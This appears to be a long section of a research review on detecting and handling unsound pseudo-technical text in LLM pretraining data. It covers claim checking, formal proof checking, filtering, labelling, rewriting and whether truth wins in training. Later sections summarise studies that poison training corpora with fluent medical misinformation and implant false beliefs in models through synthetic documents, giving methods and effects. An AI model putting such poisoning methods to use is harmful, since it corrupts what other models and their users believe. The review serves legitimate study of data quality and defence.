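Models are poor at finding factual errors without evidence or a hint about where to look. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) collected 234 published corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. They sorted the mistakes by type, such as wrong names, dates and units, then planted similar ones in other Nikkei articles. GPT-5.4 received six worked examples and had to mark the wrong words without looking anything up.

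On the planted errors, 78.7% of the words GPT-5.4 marked were wrong (its precision, P), but it found only 38.8% of the wrong words (its recall, R). Its F1 score, which combines the two as 2PR / (P + R), was 52.0%. It did best on errors that contradicted the surrounding text and much worse on those that required knowledge of the world to spot. On 147 real errors from the corrections, its F1 fell to 16.9%.

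These results bear on pseudo-technical text only by analogy. A newspaper error is usually a slip that nothing else in the article depends on. In a crank paper the main claim is wrong and the whole text is an argument for it, so the error should be easier to notice. Marking the exact words is also harder than flagging a page. Mendu and colleagues trained a small model that reached an F1 of 0.61 on whole pages of toxic ideological content, though its test labels came from GPT-4o rather than from people. Newer models probably also do better than GPT-5.4 on the Nikkei test. But no model could find every error by reasoning about the article alone, since one correction changed a company's capital from 30 million yen to 35 million.

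Claim-checking software supplies the missing evidence by splitting the page into separate claims, retrieving documents that bear on each one, and having a model score whether they support or contradict it. The splitting can be difficult. *CECOR* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The genus for Monstera acuminata has as many types as Cercis". A program must identify the plant's genus, look up how many types that genus and Cercis each have, and compare the two counts, because the comparison can be wrong even when every name in the sentence is right.

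Zhu and colleagues therefore break such claims into three kinds of step: fetching a fact, verifying a statement, and combining earlier results into a conclusion. They use these steps to insert errors into correct claims, then train a model to correct them. A corpus filter could use the same breakdown to check whether a conclusion follows from individually true facts, which Coşofreţ's conclusion about colliding gas atoms did not.

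The quality of the evidence matters at least as much. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* found that models need selected evidence to check political claims reliably, even when they can reason at length and search the web. Open search would probably work even worse for checking claims about a branded supplement, because it would mostly return the seller's own pages.

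A knowledge graph, one form of curated evidence, stores facts as pairs of things joined by a relation, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes", and a program can look up whether a claimed relation is there. Alber and colleagues applied this idea to medical text in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper. Lookups are quick, and the author's style doesn't affect them once software has extracted the claim correctly. But a relation missing from the graph may be false or merely new, so the method could penalise real discoveries. A simple graph of pairs also can't distinguish a safe dose from a dangerous one.

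Small error rates add up over a long page. If a checker wrongly rejects a fraction f of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it rejects at least one claim on a sound page with n claims is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a checker wrongly fails 2% of true claims, and its errors are independent, a page with 30 true claims has a 45% chance of at least one failure. A developer who dropped every page with a failed claim would therefore lose many accurate pages. Checking only the few claims on which the conclusion depends would make more sense.

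Checking only the mathematical pages would also save money. At 30 claims a page, checking all 23.6 billion documents in Essential-Web would take about 700 billion retrievals. Even if each retrieval cost a tenth of a cent, including the model's verdict, the total would be around $700 million. Checking the 116 million mathematical pages would cost about $3.5 million.

### Running code, redoing sums and proving theorems

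A computer can test some claims without outside documents by running a tutorial's code, recomputing a table or checking a proof. Recomputing would have caught the swapped weights in Meléndez Schofield's reply to Coşofreţ. But the article's conclusion was correct, so a failed sum is a reason to look closer, not to delete the page. A program can also run without an error message and still give the wrong answer, and an old tutorial may fail only because a library has changed.

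The strictest way to check a proof is to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the assumptions written in the file. Nearly all the risk is in the translation, since the formal statement can differ slightly from what the page claims. For example, a translator who adds an assumption the author never made may end up with a valid proof of a weaker theorem.

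Lean can check only a small fraction of technical prose. Mathematics is the first or second subject of about 0.5% of the documents in Essential-Web, and many of those pages teach or discuss mathematics without proving anything. Arithmetic and code checks apply more widely, including to physics lessons, engineering pages and programming guides. None of these methods can test the claim that a herb blocks an enzyme unless someone first supplies the measurements.

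Until recently, specialists needed months or years to translate a long proof into Lean. In 2026, AI systems do this for research-level mathematics, sometimes within days. A shortage of experts therefore no longer rules out formally checking the proofs in a corpus, though the cost of running a strong model on millions of pages still might.

Stronger provers also introduce a new kind of error. If a page states a true theorem but gives a broken proof, a capable model asked to formalise it may substitute a correct proof of its own, which Lean will accept. That result shows that the theorem is true but does not show that the page's proof is valid. To avoid this, a developer would have to translate the page's steps one by one and limit how much the model may fill in between them. A failed check is also ambiguous, because human proofs routinely skip steps that a reader can supply. Even so, this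 check is the fairest to unknown amateurs, since Lean's result does not depend on affiliation, typesetting or references.

### An over-unity motor

An over-unity motor supposedly gives out more energy than it takes in. A calm, well-written page about one might describe a battery that feeds the motor 12 volts at 2 amps, or 24 watts. The motor turns a generator, whose output meters show 230 volts of alternating current at 0.5 amps. The page gives the product of these, 115 watts, as the output power and reports an efficiency of 479%. It mentions in passing that the current lags the voltage by 81 degrees.

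Source checks would probably find nothing, because the seller's domain is on no list of news outlets and the page cites one real textbook that hasn't been retracted. A model asked to rate the site might correctly give it a low score, but for having no track record rather than for anything to do with the motor.

The wording would also pass. "Generator", "load" and "phase" are ordinary terms in electrical engineering, so a subject classifier would label the page as that, and a careful human author produces no tortured phrases. The page would probably stand out only if the seller had filled it with coined terms like "zero-point torque".

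Recomputing the page's arithmetic wouldn't reveal an error, because 12 × 2 is 24, 230 × 0.5 is 115, and 115 / 24 is 4.79. A Lean version of the calculation that defined output power as volts times amps would also be valid. If the translator added conservation of energy as an assumption, Lean could derive a contradiction, which would show that something on the page was false, but not what.

Claim checking can find the fault if it checks the right claim. A search for the motor's name and output would return pages from the seller and resellers, which all agree. A search for how to calculate the power of an alternating current would return textbooks, which contradict the page. Volts times amps gives the delivered power only when voltage and current rise and fall together. Otherwise, the delivered power is that product times the cosine of the angle between them. With that formula, the arithmetic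 check now works. The power is 230 × 0.5 × cos 81°, or about 18 watts, so the machine returns three quarters of the energy it takes in.

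## Removing, downweighting, labelling or rewriting unsound text

Once a check has exposed the motor page, or a judge has given it a low score, the developer can delete it, sample it less often in training, keep it with a label, or have a model rewrite it. Most experiments on these options used scores for general quality, so their results apply to pseudo-technical text only by analogy.

### Deleting pages below a threshold

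The simplest rule keeps a page x only if its quality score Q(x) reaches a threshold c:

keep x if Q(x) ≥ c.

*FLUX* gives the DCLM threshold as 0.018112. Only about a tenth of pages reach it, although it looks very low on a scale from 0 to 1. For an ideal classifier, the score s and the likelihood ratio r are related by s = r / (1 + r), so the threshold corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1/54. A kind of page that is 54 times rarer in the trusted set than on the web would still get in. The threshold mainly determines how much text is left, and a page above it hasn't met any absolute standard.

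Whether deleting flagged pages is worthwhile depends on how often the flags are right. Let q be the probability that a flagged page is unsound, H the harm from training on an unsound page, and B the benefit from training on a sound one. Deletion is worthwhile if qH > (1 − q)B. In the earlier example, when 1% of the pool was unsound, the judge was right about 15% of the pages it flagged. Deletion would then be worthwhile only if an unsound page did at least 5.7 times as much harm as a sound page does good, and nobody knows that ratio for pseudo-technical text. When half the pool was unsound, 95% of the same judge's flags were right, so deletion would be worthwhile even if H were only slightly more than B/19.

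*FLUX* runs two classifiers and keeps a page if either accepts it, so as to lose fewer good pages. One is DCLM's, and the other selects text similar to benchmark questions. From one Common Crawl snapshot, *FLUX* kept 50 billion tokens, compared with 40 billion for DCLM's pipeline. Using two classifiers for soundness with the same rule would also keep more sound pages, but a false page would get through if either classifier wrongly accepted it.

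### Sampling pages less often

GPT-3's developers used a random cut-off instead of a fixed one. They kept each page with probability (2 − s)⁻⁹, where s is the page's quality score. This is equivalent to drawing a new cut-off for every page, usually close to 1 but occasionally much lower.

*QuRating* samples pages without replacement, with probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is the page's rating and τ is a temperature. A very low temperature selects only the top-rated pages, and a very high one selects at random. The ratings are scaled to a variance of 1, as they would be if an eighth of the pages in a pool were rated −2, three quarters 0 and an eighth +2. In that pool, at τ = 2, pages rated −2, 0 and +2 have weights of 0.37, 1 and 2.72. The table shows the resulting mix when the sample is a small part of the pool.

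| Temperature | Rated −2 | Rated 0 | Rated +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (random sampling) | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 66.0% | 29.9% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 44.4% | 54.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Near 0 (top pages only) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In *QuRating*'s experiments, sampling pages at a temperature of 2 worked much better than taking only the top-rated pages. Models trained on the pages rated highest for educational value averaged 40.2% on benchmarks, compared with 45.0% for random pages and 46.7% for pages sampled at that temperature. Taking only the top-rated pages also did worse than random sampling for the other three qualities. If the effects of individual pages just added up, the top-rated pages should have produced the best models, so variety must matter too.

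Downweighting unsound text has two weaknesses. If nearly all pages about a motor are wrong and the filter gives every page about it the same low rating, downweighting reduces the number of these pages in the training data but not the proportion that are wrong. It also makes some false pages more common if the rating rewards presentation. At τ = 2, a false physics lesson rated +2 for educational value would be 2.7 times as likely to enter the corpus as an average page.

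### Letting small training runs set the weights

Developers can also learn the sampling weights from experiments. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes Datakit, the data pipeline of the open-model project Marin. For a recent run, Datakit started with 18.7 billion documents from 152 open datasets. After removing duplicates and benchmark answers, it assigned each document to one of 40 topics and one of five quality bands, giving 200 buckets. The team then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments with different mixtures and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the bucket weights. Held also argues for keeping some low-quality text, because much of the input a model receives in use will be messy.

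These weights favour sound text only to the extent that it improves benchmark scores. *Organize the Web* (2025) also learned mixtures from benchmark results, and found that text on science and technology helps with MMLU while tutorials help with HellaSwag. A false physics tutorial gets the same weight as a true one in the same quality band. If bucket i makes up a share wᵢ of the training text and a fraction uᵢ of that bucket is unsound, the unsound share of the corpus is Σ wᵢuᵢ. Giving more weight to well-written physics could raise this share even while benchmark scores improve.

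A developer could split every bucket by a soundness grade and add a benchmark that rewards rejecting false claims. Splitting each bucket in two would mean fitting 400 weights, which would probably take many more runs. The small models might also score too low on the new benchmark to show which mixture was better.

### Labelling pages and keeping them

Labelling keeps the page and puts a short tag in front of it, such as the page's domain name or a quality grade. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with short biographies of invented people, whose birth dates, universities and employers they chose at random. They estimated that models stored about one bit of this information per parameter when the training data contained each fact 100 times and no other text.

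Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven eighths of the training tokens junk biographies of 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. The table compares how much useful knowledge these models stored with how much models stored after 100 exposures without junk.

| Junk | Tag on useful text | Exposures to each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored |
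|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 100 | 1 |
| Random | No | 100 | as low as 1/20 |
| Random | No | 300 | about 1/3 |
| Random | No | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| Random | Yes | 100 | about 1/2 |
| Random | Yes | 300 | 1 |
| Highly repetitive | No | 100 | 1 |

The tag was a single special token at the start of every useful text, and the model had to learn what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that adding domain names to real web pages would have a similar effect, since a model could identify which domains are worth learning from.

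But their junk was irrelevant to the useful facts rather than false, so the experiment shows that useless text can slow learning, not that it misleads. A motor seller's claims copied across dozens of resellers' sites are more like the repetitive junk, which described just 1,000 people and took up almost none of the model's capacity. If such pages do harm, it is probably because the model learns the claim, which this experiment didn't measure.

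In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain name of each real web page in front of its text for the first 90% of training, then used plain text for the last 10% so that the model would also work without tags. A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks after 160 billion tokens, while a model trained without the tags needed 240 billion to match it. The tags could also steer the finished model. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site in front of the question and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Scrambled domain names worked as well as real ones, which suggests that the tags help mainly by grouping pages from the same source.

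Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the gain from this two-stage recipe, possibly because they used different data and test software. Putting full web addresses in front of 90% of the text throughout training did help when prompts included five worked examples. On those prompts, their model needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary one trained on 100 billion. Without examples, it scored 46.9% at the end of training, almost the same as the ordinary model's 46.7%. Tags with rounded educational scores didn't help.

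Rounding the scores may explain that last result. FineWeb-Edu, the corpus they used, keeps only pages that score at least 3, so rounding leaves only three distinct scores. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), used scores to one decimal place, which sped up training about as much as web addresses did. Combining the two kinds of tag gave no further gain.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why prompt length matters in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They generated sequences from artificial grammars and tagged half of the training sequences with the rules that had produced them. Given the first five tokens of each new sequence and no tag, a model trained without tags completed 81% grammatically, while one trained with the most detailed tags completed none. With 25 tokens, both completed a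 little over 80%. Models trained with tags were worse at working out which rules had produced a short passage. This could be a problem for a model trained on labelled pseudo-technical text, because a user's one-line question contains few clues to the kind of page the answer should resemble.

The probability of an answer y to an untagged question x shows what is at stake:

p(y | x) = Σ p(t | x) · p(y | x, t),

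where the sum runs over the possible tags t. Suppose a model gives the seller's answer about the motor 90% of the time after an "unsound" tag and 5% of the time after a "sound" tag. If an untagged question leaves the two tags equally likely, the model gives the seller's answer 47.5% of the time. Putting the "sound" tag in the prompt would reduce that to 5%.

Quality labels show the same dependence on the prompt in *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The team had a language model rate training documents on five criteria, including "Fact Density / Accuracy", and give each document an overall grade. They then put a tag from "low" to "high" in front of the text. The table shows results for a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained further on a broad mixture in which only the maths and code subsets had tags.

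| Tag in the test prompt | GSM8K (school maths) | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 46.8% |
| Low | 21.2% | 46.6% |
| Medium-high | 41.2% | 53.1% |
| High | 43.9% | 51.7% |

Ordinary training also averaged 46.8%, so the labels improved the average only when the prompt included a suitable one. A developer deploying the model could add that label automatically. The labels' effects were less predictable on programming tasks, where "medium-high" beat "high" on one benchmark and "low" tied for the best score on another.

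Cui and colleagues also tested whether to delete the lower grades. They trained on the top grade of a mathematical corpus, the top two grades or the top three, always with tags. Including lower grades improved results, and the gap widened with more training. With only the top grade, scores eventually fell, probably because the model had seen the same few documents too many times. This is good evidence for keeping plain or uneven mathematics with a label, but much weaker evidence for keeping wrong mathematics, since many low-graded documents may have been correct.

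A label can also include a reason. In another version, Cui and colleagues replaced the grade in front of the document with a critique of one or two sentences, written by the grading model. The benchmark average rose from 53.1% to 55.7%. For the motor page, such a critique could say that the output figure ignores the angle between voltage and current, which is much more useful than "low". But the grading model would have to notice the error first, and the rubric Cui and colleagues used is for general text quality.

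Developers already tag training documents for large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes putting the type, language, domain and source in front of every training document. The source tag could help the model distinguish a supplement seller's text from a medical journal's, though none of the tags rates accuracy.

A model could learn to follow a wrong label as readily as a right one, so if a judge often labelled confident nonsense "sound", the model could learn to produce confident nonsense after that tag. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026), models fine-tuned to follow either the tag "Reward" or the meaningless tag "Florp" did so on 97% to 100% of test items. The paper withdraws an earlier result in which models usually followed a reward tag over an explicit correctness tag. In the new tests they usually followed the correctness tag, but the paper cautions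 that this measures how tags compete, not whether models prefer the truth.

### Rewriting pages

Rewriting is meant to rescue pages that a filter would delete. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct identify the purpose of each page, reason about how to achieve it and write an improved version. They kept the top tenth of the rewritten pages by classifier score and added them to the top tenth of the originals. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture scored 44.7% on MMLU, compared with 32.6% for one trained on the selected originals alone. About 82% of the added text came from pages the filter would have discarded.

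The method assumes that many web pages contain useful knowledge but present it badly. Pseudo-technical text is usually well presented but unsound, and when it is badly written, rewriting may remove the only fault that a quality filter could detect. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that changing only the style gets some pages past an educational filter. However, a 70-billion-parameter model has learned a good deal of science, so it may correct some errors when asked to improve a page. The benchmark gains don't show how often this happens, because they could also come from clearer writing or from knowledge that the rewriter added to sound pages.

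Some rewriters are trained in a way that makes them more likely to preserve errors. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) trained models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters to rewrite pages using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. The reward was for improving the page's quality rating, keeping its meaning and structure, and staying within 1.25 times its length. Yu and Xiong compared 30,000 pages with their rewritten versions and found that about 95% of the key points survived. Developers want this when a page is sound. But one key point of the motor page is an efficiency of 479%, and a rewriter that corrected it to about 75% would seem less faithful because it contradicted the original.

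Rewriting can also introduce errors. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), language models restated patients' accounts of their illnesses in a clinical style. When the original account was in the patient's own, less clinical voice, 34% of the rewrites gave an age that the patient had not mentioned, typically off by eight years. The share of rewrites with invented details ranged from 5% to 39% depending on the model. The models apparently added details that clinical reports usually contain. A model asked to make a web article more informative could likewise add a dose or percentage that nobody measured, and pseudo-technical text often contains such figures.

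The planted-error test for judges would also work for rewriters. A developer could count how many of the planted false premises remain after rewriting, and how many new errors the rewriter adds to the unaltered pages. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) compares rewritten Portuguese pages from better and worse sources, but it grades the sources by scientific subject matter and educational value, so it doesn't test how rewriting handles unsound text.

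### When the score is wrong

Suppose a corpus has 45 pages about one bogus motor, of which 40 repeat the seller's claims and five explain the mistake. A judge flags 32 of the 40 unsound pages and wrongly flags one of the five sound ones. The table shows what a model would then train on. For labelling, it shows the pages most relevant to each kind of prompt.

| Treatment | Unsound pages | Sound pages | Unsound share |
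|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| Delete flagged pages | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Sample flagged pages a quarter as often | 16 | 4.25 | 79% |
| Label all pages, "sound" tag in the prompt | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Label all pages, no tag in the prompt | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| Rewrite flagged pages, keeping every error | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| Rewrite flagged pages, correcting half the unsound ones | 24 | 21 | 53% |

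These shares of pages don't translate directly into how often a model would believe the seller, but they do show that the judge's misses limit every treatment. Deletion still leaves eight seller's pages and only four sound ones, and the "sound" tag covers the same twelve pages.

After deletion, the model has seen few of the seller's arguments and may not recognise them when a user brings them up. With labelling, it has seen them all, but the tags may or may not make it sceptical of them. If the judge wrongly flags a sound page, deletion removes it, while labelling keeps it but teaches the model to associate a correct explanation with unsound text. Downweighting gives the page a one-in-four chance of being included. Leaving it out matters little if it is one of five similar pages, but a great deal if it is an amateur's proof that exists nowhere else. Rewriting could tidy such a proof or break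 it, particularly if the rewriting model misreads its home-made notation.

Rewriting with corrections has the lowest unsound share in the table because it turns wrong pages into correct ones. But the assumption that it corrects half the pages is optimistic, since a rewriter, like a judge, may have learned the seller's claims from the same web text.

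## When true statements win over false ones in training

Every way of treating unsound pages takes work and leaves some of them in the corpus. A developer could object that none of it is necessary, because errors cancel out when there is enough text. The argument has four steps:

1. True answers to a question agree with each other.
2. False answers scatter, because there are many ways to be wrong.
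3. Training favours the answers that compress best, and answers that follow one rule compress better than scattered ones.
4. A model therefore learns the truth even from text with many errors.

Suppose 100 pages give the melting point of a compound. Thirty give the right value, and the other 70 are split evenly among 35 different wrong values. A model that copied these frequencies would put a probability of 30% on the right value and 2% on each wrong one. Its most likely answer would be right, although most of the pages are wrong.

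According to the compression argument, the right value should get more than its 30%. An ideal compression program needs −log₂ p bits to store a token to which the model gave probability p, so lowering the training loss also shortens the compressed text. Correct answers should be easier to learn than random mistakes, because one small set of rules covers every arithmetic problem, while the model has to memorise each random mistake separately.

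### False answers that agree

If the 70 wrong pages all gave the same wrong melting point, the frequency-copying model would give that value 70% of the time. Pseudo-technical text often repeats the same errors in this way. Resellers copy a motor company's figures, and homeopaths have repeated the same two core claims for generations. *Generative AI and health misinformation* describes vaccine scepticism and alternative cancer treatments as well-known tropes, which language models can reproduce with causal explanations in scientific-sounding language.

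Some pseudo-technical texts make errors that differ from one another. If a hundred amateur physicists each propose a different replacement for relativity, a model is unlikely to learn any one of them well. But they would all agree that Einstein was wrong, so their errors on that point would reinforce each other.

True answers may also agree with each other less than the argument requires. One accurate page about a supplement might say that no trial has tested it, another that the proposed mechanism is implausible, and a third might only describe the plant. But the seller's claim is the same on every site that sells the product.

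Mohri and colleagues argue that large enough models do best without filtering, but even they expect a model to learn the wrong capital if it trains on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen". Such cases seemed rare in their page counts, which covered only textbook facts.

### Mathematics with right and wrong solutions

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether training favours correct answers when they are no more frequent than incorrect ones. The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one.

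In one version of the corpus, the errors are random. One solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15, and the next might contain an unrelated mistake. In the other version, the errors are coherent, meaning that solutions to every problem of a given type use the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

Krestnikov then measured how a trained model divides its probability between the correct solution and every incorrect solution that the error generator could have produced:

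share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)).

A model that copied the training frequencies would score 50%. The more common test compares the correct solution with a single incorrect one, which is misleading when errors can take many forms. Each problem had 12 possible errors on average. If a model with no preference put half its probability on the correct solution and spread the rest evenly over 12 errors, each error would get about 4%, and the correct solution would win every comparison.

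The table gives the share for the correct solutions. The last column uses only problems where the correct and incorrect solutions are the same length, because shorter text tends to get a higher probability and the false rules gave slightly shorter solutions.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors | Coherent false rule | Coherent false rule, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
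| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

Models with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to correct solutions over solutions with random errors. The one-to-one comparison gave 87.4% for the same models, which makes the preference look about four times as large, measured from 50%. When the errors followed coherent rules, the models showed no preference for correct solutions at any size.

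Small models put probability even on errors that never occurred in training, so the very low shares in the random column don't mean that they prefer errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no errors, the correct solutions got 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. This effect could hide a small preference for the truth at the smaller sizes. On a second corpus, built differently, the preference for truth over random errors was already visible at 12 million parameters (57.6%) and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

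The preference for true statements showed no sign of growing with model size. From 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share was between 54.5% and 56.8% against random errors and between 49.3% and 50.7% against a coherent rule. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the table, because the larger models used a newer architecture and were tested on problems they had not seen.

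The kind of error also affected how well the models solved problems themselves. The 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained with coherent errors. Part of this gap could arise just because random errors are scattered across many answers, since the correct answer can be a model's most likely one simply because the false answers split the remaining probability.

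The frequency of coherent errors strongly affected which solution models preferred. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models with 3.5 million parameters preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. Random errors had much less effect, even in large numbers. With four random errors for every correct solution, models with 86 million parameters still assigned 36.1% of the probability to the correct one, compared with the 20% they would have assigned by matching the frequencies in the data.

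#### One coherent rule that lost

Krestnikov reports one exception, in which the truth won over a perfectly consistent false rule. The rule added the same constant to the first multiplication in each problem and left the rest of the derivation correct. Correct solutions won 55.6% of the time at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million.

Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. Perhaps the correct steps around the error helped the model learn normal arithmetic, which counted against the rule. Another experiment is consistent with this. When problems with coherent errors included checks that depended on other kinds of mathematics, models with 3.5 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of comparisons, up from 47.2%. This result uses only the one-to-one measure. If the explanation is right, a false theory would do best in text that never tests it. That could help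 claims about impossible motors, because their sellers seldom publish independent measurements.

#### Predictability instead of compression

In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Krestnikov argued that models prefer the truth more strongly when the false system is more complicated and so harder to compress, but withdrew this claim after better measurements. In one test, the false rule used a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. The correct share at 86 million parameters was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively, so adding constants did not strengthen the preference for the truth.

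The correct share did depend on whether the model could predict the error. Krestnikov let one visible digit in the problem determine which error appeared, a pattern that models can learn. In models with 418 million or more parameters, the correct share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. The correct solution was still more likely than the error that the digit selected, with 65.1% of the probability between the two at 474 million parameters. The lower share may therefore mean that the models were less sure of the right answer, not that they had adopted the false system.

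The third step of the cancellation argument is therefore poorly supported. Models gained a modest preference for truth over unpredictable errors, but these results don't show that compression caused it, and the preference disappeared for most errors that followed a rule. It also disappeared in ordinary prose when Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models then preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

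The experiment applies to pseudo-technical text by analogy. Its models were tiny by current standards and were trained only on problems, half of which had wrong solutions. Web data contains a huge amount of correct physics that conflicts with a perpetual-motion page, which should help a model trained on it reject the page. Correct text would help much less with a made-up effect of a rare herb, because no general principle rules that effect out.

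### A small amount of medical misinformation

Alber and colleagues, whose fact-checking method uses a graph of medical knowledge, also tested what happens when medical misinformation enters a training corpus. According to the news site TechSpot, they chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation and substituted it for some of the text in the Pile, a widely used open training corpus. These articles are much closer to pseudo-technical text than wrong algebra is, because they were fluent, medical in style and false.

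At the higher doses, misinformation replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one field. The resulting models produced more misinformation on the chosen topics and more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles did not cover. The team then lowered the dose to find a level that did no harm. When misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, over 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information, according to TechSpot. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this dose raised harmful completions by 4.8%. The increase is more useful than the 7% figure because models trained on the normal corpus also make medical errors.

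A 0.001% dose of misinformation could be a much larger share of the text on one topic. The 60 topics appear in about 4.5% of the Pile's documents, or very roughly 0.075% per topic. If all the misinformation concerned one average topic, it would make up about 1.3% of the text on that topic. Other text would still outnumber it by about 75 to one, yet the errors persisted. This is probably because most documents that mention a drug don't address the specific false claim, and the few that do are outnumbered by the articles written to promote it.

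The altered models did about as well as normal ones on all five medical benchmarks, so these standard tests did not reveal the damage. Neither instruction tuning nor changes to the prompt repaired the models. However, NYU Langone, the medical centre where Eric Oermann leads the team, reports that checking the models' output against the knowledge graph caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

These results are among the most direct evidence that fluent false text can do harm during training. But the misinformation was more concentrated than stray errors on the web, because the team chose the topics and wrote the text to mislead. The study measured harmful medical statements, so it doesn't show whether the models reasoned worse about anything else.

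### False beliefs from synthetic documents

AI safety researchers have also studied coherent falsehoods, but as a way to control what a model believes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) continued training Llama 3.3 70B on equal numbers of ordinary web pages and synthetic documents that treated a false fact as true. They tested 24 false facts at four levels of plausibility.

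Most of the false facts affected more than direct answers. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven. Models also defended such beliefs over several turns when another model pointed out contradictions. Asking Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, to think for longer made little difference, at least up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F.

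Plausibility made a large difference. Slocum and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to look for a general signal that separates the implanted falsehoods from true statements. The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Facts the probe mistook for true ones |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group | All |
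| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | None |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | None |

The concrete example is close to pseudo-technical text because it sounds scientific and only a reader who knows some chemistry would object. Models generally used false facts of this kind in tasks and kept to them when challenged, even though the probe could distinguish them from real knowledge. The gravity example was less robust. The model applied the inverse cube law when it solved physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. How plausible the original model rated a falsehood predicted much of how well it took hold, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. By this measure,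 a supplement seller's invented enzyme pathway should be easier for a model to absorb than claims about a free-energy motor.

Models also believed a falsehood more when the documents agreed with each other and stated it clearly. Making the documents look more realistic had a much smaller effect. Attributing the claims to famous people and institutions, or removing all such names, made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. A developer therefore can't count on a model to discount a false claim that has no reputable source.

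Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found that false statements had a much narrower effect in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained eight models, with up to 48 billion parameters, on short statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After training on 1,000 statements per false capital, the models preferred the false answer on 96% to 100% of direct questions. They then had each model play games in which it answered seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule picked a capital from the answers. The rule picked the false capital in only 3% to 21% of games, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than after matching training on true statements.

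The difference between the two studies may come from how varied their training text was. Slocum and colleagues found that paraphrasing one description of a falsehood worked about as well as writing many kinds of document when the model was asked about the falsehood directly, but much less well when the model had to apply it elsewhere. A set of articles can give a model mechanisms, examples and consequences to reason with, rather than just an answer to repeat. Pseudo-technical text tends to include these. The studies used different models and tests, so this comparison is only suggestive.

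Training a model on a false claim can also change its other beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that implanted facts consistently shifted related beliefs in a model with 3 billion parameters, but also shifted unrelated ones. Unrelated beliefs were more stable in a model with 8 billion parameters.

Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment used real misinformation from Facebook. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over fires, but charged only 24 of them with lighting fires deliberately. After training on the posts, models claimed in 15 of 36 answers about the fires that people had been arrested for arson, compared with three answers after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text. The models often made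 the claim without repeating the inflated number. They also made it after training on misleadingly worded text that gave the correct count of 24. Similarly, a model trained on a motor seller's page might still claim that the motor works, even if the page's efficiency figure had been corrected.

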